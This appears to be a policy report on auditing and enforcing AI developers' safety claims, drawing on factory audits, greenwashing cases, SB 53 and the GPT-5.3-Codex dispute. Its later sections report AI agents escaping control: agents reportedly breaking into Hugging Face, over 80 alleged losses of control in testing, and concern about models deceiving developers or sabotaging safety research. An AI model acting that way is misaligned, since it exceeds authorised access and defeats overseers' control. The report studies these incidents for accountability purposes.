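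But the developer would still choose its IVO. The bill bans payment by results only for the yearly compliance auditor and leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations. Extending the ban to IVOs would help only a little. An IVO that earned $10 million a year from a developer and wrote a harsh report would still get that year's fee, but it might lose the next four years' contracts, worth $40 million.

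The pressure could be worse than in Gujarat, because probably fewer than ten companies would qualify as very large, and one of them could easily provide half of an IVO's income. Credit ratings offer some evidence on this. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

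### Protecting the verifier from lawsuits

The bill would also make licensed IVOs almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that a June draft already contained such protection. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a model destroyed $2 billion of property without hurting anybody, the owners could not sue the IVO.

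The practical reason for this is that an evaluator with a few dozen staff could not survive a billion-dollar lawsuit and probably couldn't buy insurance against one. Without protection, competent organisations might refuse the work. But fear of a lawsuit is one of the few things that can outweigh fear of losing a client. A narrower shield would cap an IVO's damages at, say, several times its yearly fees and let victims sue for gross negligence. An IVO could insure against a loss of that size and would still have a reason to be careful.

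An IVO could also lose its licence, and that threat would replace some of the lost deterrent. The government would have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives IVOs a useful incentive to report problems, but it could also lead them to list every weakness they can think of, and a report with 80 warnings may be no more useful than one with none.

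### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act, which sponsors from both parties introduced on 23 July, has not become law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed that the House had referred it to two committees and listed no later action. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had pushed for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models. Eleven other or related AI measures may have moved faster, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none had reached the House floor. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

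OpenAI supports the measure (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Germer, writing from the accounting profession, called it a meaningful step but argued that it still lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events (*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, 2026).

States have tried other versions. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law and AI also published, summarises three of them:

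- California's SB 813 failed this session. It would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general.
- Connecticut enacted a pilot this spring. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and their certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it.
- Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

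Illinois took a different route. Its legislature passed SB 315, which requires independent audits of developers, as IAPP reported in June.

The FRONTIER Act protects the verifier, while the California and Connecticut versions reward the developer. A reward can lead companies to volunteer for an audit, but it also makes a lenient certifier more valuable. If a certificate saves a developer $50 million in expected damages, a certifier known for passing everyone can charge a lot for it.

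### Should verifiers compete?

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for competing private verifiers. Fathom is a non-profit that promotes the independent verification organization (IVO) model and takes no money from AI companies. It wants government to set the safety outcomes and licensed private bodies to check them, with developers doing neither. It argues that governments can't keep up with the technology and that companies shouldn't be expected to evaluate their own work.

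Competition between verifiers has advantages. A single public tester with a poor method would be wrong about every model, and no rival result would reveal the mistake. Several verifiers can try different methods, and under the FRONTIER Act each would have to submit its method to the government for approval. Private bodies can also usually pay enough to hire people who would otherwise work for developers.

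The objection in AI Frontiers is that verifiers compete to please whoever selects and pays them, which under these laws would typically be the developer. Such competition in Gujarat drove the price of an audit below the cost of taking samples, and many of the best auditors left.

Verifiers could instead compete for the regulator's approval. The government would license several, assign them to developers, recheck some of their results and give more work to the most accurate. Developers could no longer reward leniency, but verifiers would still have a reason to improve their methods. Developers would need a way to object to a verifier with a conflict of interest or poor security, but not to one that was merely strict.

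### Insurers or a common pool

The essay's alternative is compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that has to pay for the damage wants an accurate estimate of the risk. If it covers $1 billion of harm and believes the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, it needs to charge at least $1 million a year. If the true chance is 1 in 100, it should charge at least $10 million, so an insurer that believes a lenient auditor and charges $1 million loses $9 million a year on average.

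An insurer that pays for the audit has a reason to want bad news, which a developer seldom has. But the developer still chooses its insurer and will tend to pick the cheapest, which may be the one that has underestimated the risk most. An insurer also cares only about the losses it would have to pay. If a disaster costs $100 billion and the policy covers $1 billion, the insurer bears 1 percent of the harm. Insurers could therefore be well suited to paying for audits of ordinary accidents, such as lost files and faulty code, where claims will be frequent enough to correct their estimates, but they too would be guessing about catastrophes.

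A common pool is closer to what worked in Gujarat. Each large developer would pay a levy, and a public body would use the money to assign and pay auditors. Eight developers paying $15 million each would provide $120 million a year. Researchers raised the money for the Gujarat pool, so the experiment doesn't show how companies would respond to a levy. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a fee to cover their registration, and Congress could extend that fee to cover audits. The pool's weak point is the body that runs it, because a government that wanted favorable audits of its national champions could appoint lenient auditors.

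### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues also recommend a non-profit body to supervise AI auditors. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The board decides which firms may audit listed companies, and it investigates and fines them. However, Congress left companies to pay their own auditors, and it rejected compulsory auditor rotation even though three former heads of the securities regulator had testified for it.

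Here is how the main options compare:

| Option | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Tried on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVOs in the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | No, the bill has not passed |
| Connecticut's pilot | Typically the developer, from up to five approved bodies | Typically the developer | Enacted this spring |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | No |
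| Common pool | A public body, at random | All large developers, through a levy | No, only on factories |
| Auditor of auditors | Whoever did before | Whoever did before | No |

Supervision can be combined with any of the other options, and it is probably the easiest to add to the FRONTIER Act. The bill already lets the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. It doesn't require the department to pick cases at random or to use a different IVO, and without both conditions the power is much weaker than a back-check. Adding them would cost little, since if eight developers each received two reports a year, a 20 percent sample would mean about three repeat assessments.

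## What greenwashing cases punish and how companies respond

Accurate audits made Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaner partly because the regulator could cut off their electricity. Someone must also be able to act against false public claims, and greenwashing cases show how courts and regulators have done so. Penalties so far have depended less on how much pollution a claim hid than on how precise it was, who sued, and whether anyone could compare it with the company's own records.

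| Company | What it told the public | Law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWS, United States | It followed its own policy on responsible investing | Investment Advisers Act | $19 million penalty |
| DWS, Germany | It was a "leader" in responsible investing | Fine for negligent infringement | €25 million fine |
| Vanguard, Australia | It screened the bonds in an ethical fund | ASIC Act | A$12.9 million penalty |
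| C-Quest Capital, United States | Its survey data showed how much fuel its stoves saved | Commodity Exchange Act | $1 million penalty |
| KLM, Netherlands | Passengers could fly more sustainably | Unfair Commercial Practices Act | €18,211.53 in legal costs |
| Apple, Germany | Its watch was "CO2-neutral" | Unfair Competition Act | Order to stop the claim |

Public authorities brought the first four cases, and campaign groups brought the last two under consumer law. The campaign groups mainly sought orders to stop the claims, which explains some of the difference in money.

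### Policies that staff did not follow

DWS, the asset management arm of Deutsche Bank, had a written policy on how its staff should weigh environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors when choosing investments. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that DWS failed to carry out parts of this policy from August 2018 until late 2021, while leading clients to believe that it did. It also found that DWS had no adequate procedures for checking that its public statements were accurate. DWS settled without admitting or denying the findings. Of the $25 million it agreed to pay, $6 million was for unrelated anti-money laundering failures (SEC, *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations*, 2023).

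German prosecutors also objected to slogans. In April 2025, they found that DWS's claims to be a "leader" in ESG and to have ESG as part of its "DNA" did not match reality, according to TerraDaily's *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025). DWS accepted the 25 million euro fine and admitted that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant".

Prosecutors had more evidence against DWS than its slogan about the company's DNA, a claim nobody can measure. The whistleblower Desiree Fixler had alleged that DWS's 2020 annual report overstated its ESG credentials, according to the law firm Peters & Peters' summary, *German prosecutors fine DWS €25 million over greenwashing* (2025), which lists the case as closed. After police raided DWS in 2022, prosecutors cited signs that the company had considered ESG factors in only a minority of investments, contrary to its sales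 prospectuses (IPE). The final penalty covered documentation and internal controls as well as marketing, Banking Dive reported.

Vanguard's case shows that a gap between what a company claims and what it does can last for years. In August 2018, its Australian company launched an "ethically conscious" bond fund and told investors that it screened out issuers involved in businesses such as fossil fuels and alcohol. In February 2021, about 74 percent of the fund by value had not been screened, mostly because the screen left out government debt and most securitised debt.

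According to evidence in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)* (2024), a certification body warned Vanguard in the month the fund launched that the product documents didn't accurately describe the screening. Vanguard had applied to the body for an ethical label. The body estimated that the screening covered only 15 to 16 percent of the fund, and a Vanguard analyst replied that the figure was 48 percent. Vanguard corrected its documents 30 months later.

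Both sides agreed that Vanguard had not set out to break the law, but the judge found that it had made some of its statements, including those in a media release and a YouTube interview, with reckless disregard for their accuracy. The judge considered Vanguard's product documents and website less inaccurate because they promised only that it screened securities issued by companies. They were still misleading, because the screen missed most private companies and some subsidiaries.

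ASIC, the Australian regulator, called the penalty the highest yet for greenwashing. It was more than twelve times the revenue the fund had earned from 2018 to 2020, which was about A$1.03 million. A company that cared only about that revenue would expect to lose money on the deception if its chance of getting caught were above 8 percent. But the fund also improved Vanguard's reputation, and nobody could quantify that benefit. The penalty was about 4 percent of Vanguard's total revenue of A$297 million in 2020.

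### False data behind credits

C-Quest Capital developed cookstove projects whose carbon credits depended partly on household surveys. In October 2024, US authorities alleged that managers had altered survey results to obtain millions of credits the projects had not earned.

The company settled with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates commodity markets, and agreed to cancel or retire credits to make up for the excess. Prosecutors charged the former chief executive with fraud, which remains an allegation. The former chief operating officer pleaded guilty. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, which had self-reported the misconduct.

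A forest developer can use an inflated baseline to collect fifteen times as many credits as it should without facing a fraud charge. The forecast may have been absurd, but it followed an approved method, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer didn't believe it. An altered survey is much easier to prosecute because the original answers exist and someone changed them.

### Nineteen advertisements for KLM

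Fossil Free, a Dutch campaign group, sued the airline KLM in July 2022 over 19 advertisements. The District Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled 20 months later that 15 of the advertisements were misleading. One was a poster at Schiphol airport with a child on a swing and an invitation to join KLM in creating "a more sustainable future". The court objected that KLM had not explained what the environmental benefit was or how flying with KLM would contribute to it.

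Other advertisements promised too much. KLM sold a product called CO2ZERO, which let passengers pay for tree planting or alternative fuel, but neither brought a flight's emissions close to zero. KLM also called the first passenger flight on synthetic kerosene a milestone, but later told the court that there had been no second flight and that it had none planned.

The four advertisements that survived are just as useful to anyone who drafts or judges a safety claim. One had a table of KLM's emissions from 2005 to 2020, and Fossil Free hadn't adequately explained what was wrong with it. The table ended in the first year of the pandemic, which would make any airline's emissions trend look better. Two made no claim about KLM or its products, including one that told people that if they did fly, there were always ways to reduce their impact. The court held that the last, about business travel,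 fell outside consumer law because it wasn't aimed at consumers. An AI developer that sells mainly to companies might benefit from the same exclusion.

The court ruled against KLM but imposed almost no sanction. KLM had already stopped running the advertisements, to "sit on the safe side", so the court found nothing left to forbid. The court also refused to ban "similar" advertisements, partly because nobody could say in advance which ones would mislead, and KLM might avoid lawful statements to be safe. It didn't order a correction either. KLM had to pay about €18,000 in legal costs. The Climate Litigation Database's *FossielVrij NL v. KLM* lists the case as decided and shows no later ruling.

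The KLM judgment suggests that vague claims are less legally safe than commonly believed. Dutch law, which implements an EU directive, requires a trader to prove that its information is correct, so vagueness counted against KLM, although the company escaped punishment.

### A neutral watch and a lease that ends in 2029

Apple's claim about its watch was far more absolute than KLM's slogans, and one fact about its carbon credits was enough to defeat it. Apple said that it had cut the watch's emissions by 75 percent and covered the other 25 percent with carbon credits, some of which came from eucalyptus plantations in Paraguay. The Frankfurt regional court found that the leases on 75 percent of the project land ran only until 2029 and that Apple couldn't guarantee their renewal, according to ESG Dive. The court thought buyers would expect the compensation to last until at least 2050.

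If all the credits had come from that project and been spread evenly over its land, the short leases would have affected about 19 percent of the watch's original emissions (75 percent of 25 percent). Apple could have advertised the 75 percent cut without relying on the plantations, but calling the watch "neutral" made the whole claim depend on them, and they were its weakest part.

The court based its August 2025 ruling on Germany's ban on misleading advertising (Pohlmann & Company's *Greenwashing allegations*). Apple responded that the court had "broadly upheld" its approach. Peters & Peters' *German Court restrict Apple from advertising smartwatches as 'carbon neutral'* (2025) lists the case as ongoing.

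Deutsche Umwelthilfe, the environmental group that sued Apple, has since won cases about promises for the distant future. In June, Mittelstand Cafe published the group's press release *Deutsche Umwelthilfe erwirkt Gerichtsurteil gegen den Chemiekonzern Bayer wegen Greenwashing-Versprechen* (2026), about a ruling against the chemicals company Bayer. Bayer had advertised a balanced carbon account from 2050 but, according to the group, gave no plausible measures for reaching it. *Greenwashing* (Hesse, 2026) reported on 4 December that a Düsseldorf court had barred Vodafone from advertising its 2040 net-zero target without an adequate explanation.

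A court can check in 2026 whether a company has explained what its promise for 2040 means and how it intends to keep it, but not whether the promise will come true. Neither ruling therefore means that the company will miss its target.

### Europe bans the phrase

The EU has now removed the need to investigate many of these claims one at a time. Since 27 September 2026, its directive on empowering consumers for the green transition has banned companies from telling consumers that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on the climate if the claim relies on offsets. The ban applies regardless of the quality of the credits. It also covers services, and Deutsche Umwelthilfe is already using it against the airline Swiss, which advertises "CO2-neutral" flying.

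The directive also restricts general words such as "eco-friendly" and bans sustainability labels not backed by a certification scheme or a public authority. A company that advertises a future environmental target must publish a detailed, realistic plan with measurable steps, and an independent expert must regularly check the company's progress. A company can still say it pays for climate projects, as long as it doesn't present the payment as lowering a product's own emissions.

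A second law, the Green Claims Directive, would have required companies to support specific environmental claims with evidence and get an independent verifier's approval before using them. The European Commission proposed it in March 2023. In June 2025, the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, objecting that the version under negotiation would burden millions of very small businesses. The last scheduled round of talks was cancelled. The ban on offset-based claims therefore took effect without the proposed advance checks.

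### When a ban works better than proof

Apple introduced the watches it marketed as carbon neutral in September 2023, and the German ruling came almost two years later. It covered three models in one country, and the judges had to consider leases in Paraguay. Under the new directive, a court needs to establish only that Apple made the claim and relied on offsets for it. That is much cheaper to prove, so a small campaign group or a competitor can afford to bring a case.

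A ban on "neutral" also stops companies with excellent credits from using the word, but they lose little when they have a truthful alternative. Apple can still advertise its 75 percent emissions cut, and buyers learn more from that than from "neutral". A ban makes sense when a type of claim is usually unsound and honest companies can easily make a better one.

Case-by-case proof suits claims that are true for some companies and false for others. For example, banning companies from publishing emissions figures would be absurd, because some are right. A general rule against misleading people also covers new wording that companies could use to get around a banned phrase. The EU sensibly kept its general rule alongside its bans.

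An AI regulator could restrict the bare claim that a model "is safe", as the EU restricts "carbon neutral", and require the developer to name the test, the model version and the result instead. Honest developers would lose little. Banning ratings such as "low risk" would do more damage, because outside reviewers like METR can dispute a rating when the argument for it is published.

### What companies did next

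The best measurement of how companies changed their behaviour comes from a scandal rather than a court case. *An Autopsy of the Voluntary Carbon Market* (Panizza, Tripoli and Weder di Mauro, 2026) compared companies that stopped buying offsets after the January 2023 investigation into rainforest credits with companies that continued. From before the investigation to after it, direct emissions from their own operations, per unit of revenue, fell by about 12.7 percent more at the companies that stopped, though the uncertainty is wide, from roughly 4 to 20 percent.

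The researchers think cheap offsets had given companies a reason to put off cutting their own emissions, which would be a problem even if every credit were perfect. They repeated the comparison, generously assuming that every credit had cancelled a full tonne. The companies that had quit offsets were still about 7.4 percent ahead, though that result is only borderline significant.

But the companies chose for themselves whether to quit offsets, and those with good plans for cutting emissions may have found it easiest. The airline easyJet, which the paper uses as an example, announced in September 2022 that it would drop offsets and spend the money on newer aircraft, efficiency and alternative fuel. That was four months before the investigation came out. The study also found no clear difference in emissions from purchased energy, or in total emissions.

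Companies that cut their offset purchases by at least 70 percent without stopping showed no clear improvement. The paper suggests that only stopping completely changes a company's incentives, but its estimate for the companies that cut back is so imprecise that the effect could be as large as for the companies that stopped.

Some companies have also withdrawn claims, according to court records and company statements. KLM dropped its advertisements but maintained that they were lawful, and Apple has been phasing out "carbon neutral" in line with the EU directive. Neither change shows whether the company also cut its emissions. Vanguard found no material rise in withdrawals after it disclosed the screening errors. The judge declined to conclude from this that customers had never cared about the screening, because tax and past returns also affect a decision to sell.

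The evidence is weaker for "greenhushing", in which companies keep quiet about their climate targets or work. South Pole, the developer of the Kariba forest project, reported in 2022 that about a quarter of surveyed companies with science-based targets didn't plan to publicise them. The survey recorded companies' stated plans and couldn't show that lawsuits were the reason for them. South Pole also sells credits and climate advice, so it has an interest in companies continuing to talk about their targets.

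Apple warned during its German case that such lawsuits would discourage companies from acting on climate, according to Insurance Journal's *Apple Watch Not a 'CO2-Neutral Product,' German Court Finds* (2025). That may be true of some companies, but a defendant's warning doesn't show how many. A fall in the number of green claims wouldn't show this either, because some of the missing claims would have been false. Researchers would need to find out which companies kept cutting emissions but stopped talking about it, and which stopped doing both.

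### Precise promises carry the most legal risk

Suppose three AI developers each release a model without testing whether it helps users with weapons. The first had promised to run a named test on every final model before release. The second had said safety was at the heart of everything it did, and the third had said nothing.

The first developer is like DWS or Vanguard. A regulator can compare its promise with the test records and show that the promise was false. To pursue the second, the regulator would need evidence about the company's overall conduct, as the German prosecutors had against DWS. The third made no statement that could deceive anyone, though its model may be just as dangerous. Yet before the missed test, the first developer's customers knew the most about what they were buying. If regulators punish only false statements, a cautious lawyer will advise the other two developers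 against making a promise like the first's.

Regulators shouldn't weaken penalties for false promises, since a precise promise is useful only if breaking it has consequences. They can instead make vagueness and silence less attractive. Requiring a company to prove what it says, as the Dutch law does, makes a vague claim harder to defend. Discouraging silence requires a duty to report, because a law against deception doesn't apply to a company that says nothing.

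Regulators can also go easier on companies that correct themselves quickly, as US prosecutors did with C-Quest. Vanguard's fund had only 12 investors at the end of the month in which the certification body sent its warning, and 959 by the time Vanguard corrected its documents.

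## How AI safety claims are enforced

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and not mislead people about it. New York and the European Union have similar rules. But California's attorney general relied on much older laws when suing OpenAI over its safety claims in November.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework describing how they approach ten topics, including capability thresholds, the safeguards based on those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of models that only the developer's own staff can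 use.

The developer decides what to promise under each heading. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". With each new model, a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

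Nearly all of this concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerely believing an unreasonable claim is not a defence. The exemption covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its own framework can owe a penalty even if it honestly misread the document.

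The penalty under SB 53 depends on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), employees can sue over retaliation for reporting a danger, but the law gives nobody else a right to sue. The penalty section names only large developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to smaller ones too.

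An earlier version of the bill was much stronger. According to the committee's analysis, legislators tried to satisfy opponents by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, adding the good-faith exception and making risk assessments of internal models confidential.

### New York and the European Union

*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach, but gives developers much less time to report incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and any fines come from the Act rather than the code.

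| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (code and AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer, following steps set out in the code |
| What the public sees | The framework and a report on each new model | The framework and a report on each new model | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk |
| What the regulator also sees | Summaries of internal risk assessments, and incident reports | Summaries of risk assessments, and incident reports | The full framework, a full report on each model, and incident reports |
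| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Not required | Not required | Required, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

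The EU code leaves developers less freedom. Independent experts led its drafting. Developers that sign the safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. The European Commission can question that decision, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model itself and impose fines.

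Even so, Europeans may see less than Californians do, because the full documents go to the regulator and the public may get only summaries. Developers that need an outside evaluator under the code also usually choose their own, which creates the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat's factory audits.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

SB 53 had its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, this was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

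OpenAI's framework bars the release of a model rated "High" until safeguards are in place (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had added several safeguards against misuse by customers, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced features. The dispute was instead about safeguards against the model itself deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

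The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI's safety framework required certain safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the system card had clarified it. It also said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, California's AI safety law (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

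OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything, and OpenAI published its interpretation alongside the model. But it offered that interpretation only when the rule was about to apply. It also conceded that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

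Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and found no ambiguity. Two other critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion, Gallagher says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's own research. The critics may be right, but a watchdog and a bill's sponsor aren't neutral, and no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

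Under SB 53, a court would have to consider separately whether OpenAI made false or misleading public statements and whether it failed to follow its own framework. On the first charge, OpenAI could argue that its statements were reasonable and made in good faith, and the framework's ambiguous wording would help. That good-faith exception wouldn't apply to the second charge. The court would have to decide what the framework meant, and if it agreed with the Midas Project, OpenAI would have violated the law even if it had sincerely read the framework differently.

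The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months later, it has announced no case over the release. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, experts questioned whether the company had properly implemented the safeguard (Fortune (2026)).

### California sues over Hugging Face

That break-in brought a much stronger response. In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

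The California Department of Justice sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments with constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it has refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knows about.

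OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep cooperating with the attorney general (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). A few days earlier, four non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies, alleging that several developers were investigating similar incidents (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*). The non-profits' allegation gives OpenAI's point some support, but OpenAI's own assurances could still be inaccurate even if the whole industry has the same problem. No court has ruled on the allegations in either case.

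The state's complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law on its cover, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on violations of other laws, so the state could still invoke SB 53. But SB 53 fits the incident poorly, because its reporting rules count a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone. Other incidents count if they cause harm on a catastrophic scale, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer that lost control of its agents 80 times without hurting anyone might therefore have nothing to report.

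Legislators had narrowed some of those definitions to incidents that cause actual harm. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an AI executive who thinks the change could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors and may also be necessary.

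### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating AI companies. CBS News reported in October, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

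A subpoena is a request for evidence and doesn't show that either company deceived anyone. If the FTC finds deception, it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of its general ban on deceptive practices. It can get an order requiring the company to stop or start specific practices, and a company that breaks the order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. Such an order could be more useful than a fine in AI, because a developer can rewrite its own framework but needs the agency's agreement to change the order.

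### Claims about what AI can do

Regulators have more experience with companies that exaggerate how much AI they use. In March 2024, the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over "AI washing". Delphia had told clients that it used their data, such as spending and social media activity, to make its AI better at choosing investments. It had no such system, and it kept making the claim after admitting this to SEC examiners in 2021. Global Predictions called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser and couldn't support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

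Investigators could settle Delphia's claim by asking to see the system. A safety claim is much harder to check because it predicts what a model will do across millions of uses, and a model can pass every test and still fail in a way nobody tested for. Someone who buys an AI product that doesn't work will often notice, but the customers of an unsafe model may notice nothing until it harms a stranger. That may be why California added public nuisance to its case, since nuisance law protects people who never bought anything or read a company's claims.

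Developers also gain from overstating what a model can do when they sell it, and from understating it when a high rating would trigger expensive safeguards. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex in its system card as able to take on "long-running tasks", but maintained that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. Both statements can be true, because a person can steer the model during a long task. But a regulator should compare a developer's sales material with its risk assessment and ask about any apparent conflict.

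Investors also sued Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, after one of its cars hit a pedestrian in 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. Pao and colleagues describe a March 2025 ruling that let key claims proceed. Investors could sue over "Level 4 autonomy" because the term has a technical definition, but not over "fully driverless", which the court found meant only that no safety driver was in the car. The court also found that Cruise's public account of the crash differed enough from what it had to tell regulators to support the allegation that the company knew its public account was false.

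SB 53 and the RAISE Act will create many more such records for lawyers to compare with what companies tell investors. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023.

### What a $1 million penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses:

largest gain deterred = chance that someone finds and proves the violation × total cost to the company if they do

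If the chance is one in five, a $1 million penalty deters only violations worth less than $200,000.

Suppose a developer can release a model 30 days earlier by skipping a safeguard, and each day brings $10 million in extra profit. The developer gains $300 million, while an expected penalty of $200,000 equals about half an hour of the extra profit. Even a certain penalty of $1 million, the maximum under SB 53, wouldn't deter it. The smallest company that counts as a large developer under SB 53 takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum is less than one day of its revenue.

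These figures are invented, but real safeguards are expensive. OpenAI said that tighter security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

Other losses can be far larger than the penalty:

| If someone proves the violation | Cost to the developer | Largest gain deterred at one in five |
|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 penalty | $1 million | $200,000 |
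| The $10 million penalty in the earlier bill | $10 million | $2 million |
| Thirty SB 53 penalties | $30 million | $6 million |
| A court order that delays the next model by 30 days | $300 million | $60 million |
| Customers leave, costing $500 million in profit | $500 million | $100 million |
| The maximum EU fine on revenue of $20 billion | $600 million | $120 million |

The count of thirty penalties depends on a court treating each day of a month as a separate violation. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, and a court might find only one, or perhaps two if the developer both broke its framework and lied about it. The attorney general can also seek up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. Courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled, so misleading 400 people could lead to penalties of up to $1 million.

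If one proved violation led to all three of an SB 53 penalty, the court-ordered delay and the lost customers, the developer would lose $801 million. With a one-in-five chance of proof, its expected loss would be about $160 million, less than it would gain by skipping the safeguard. Skipping it would remain profitable unless the chance of proof rose above 37 percent.

Losing customers is the least certain consequence. Customers may not react at all, as Vanguard's apparently didn't. When they do, the damage can come sooner than a legal penalty because an accusation can hurt a company's reputation long before anyone proves it, but this also harms companies that did nothing wrong.

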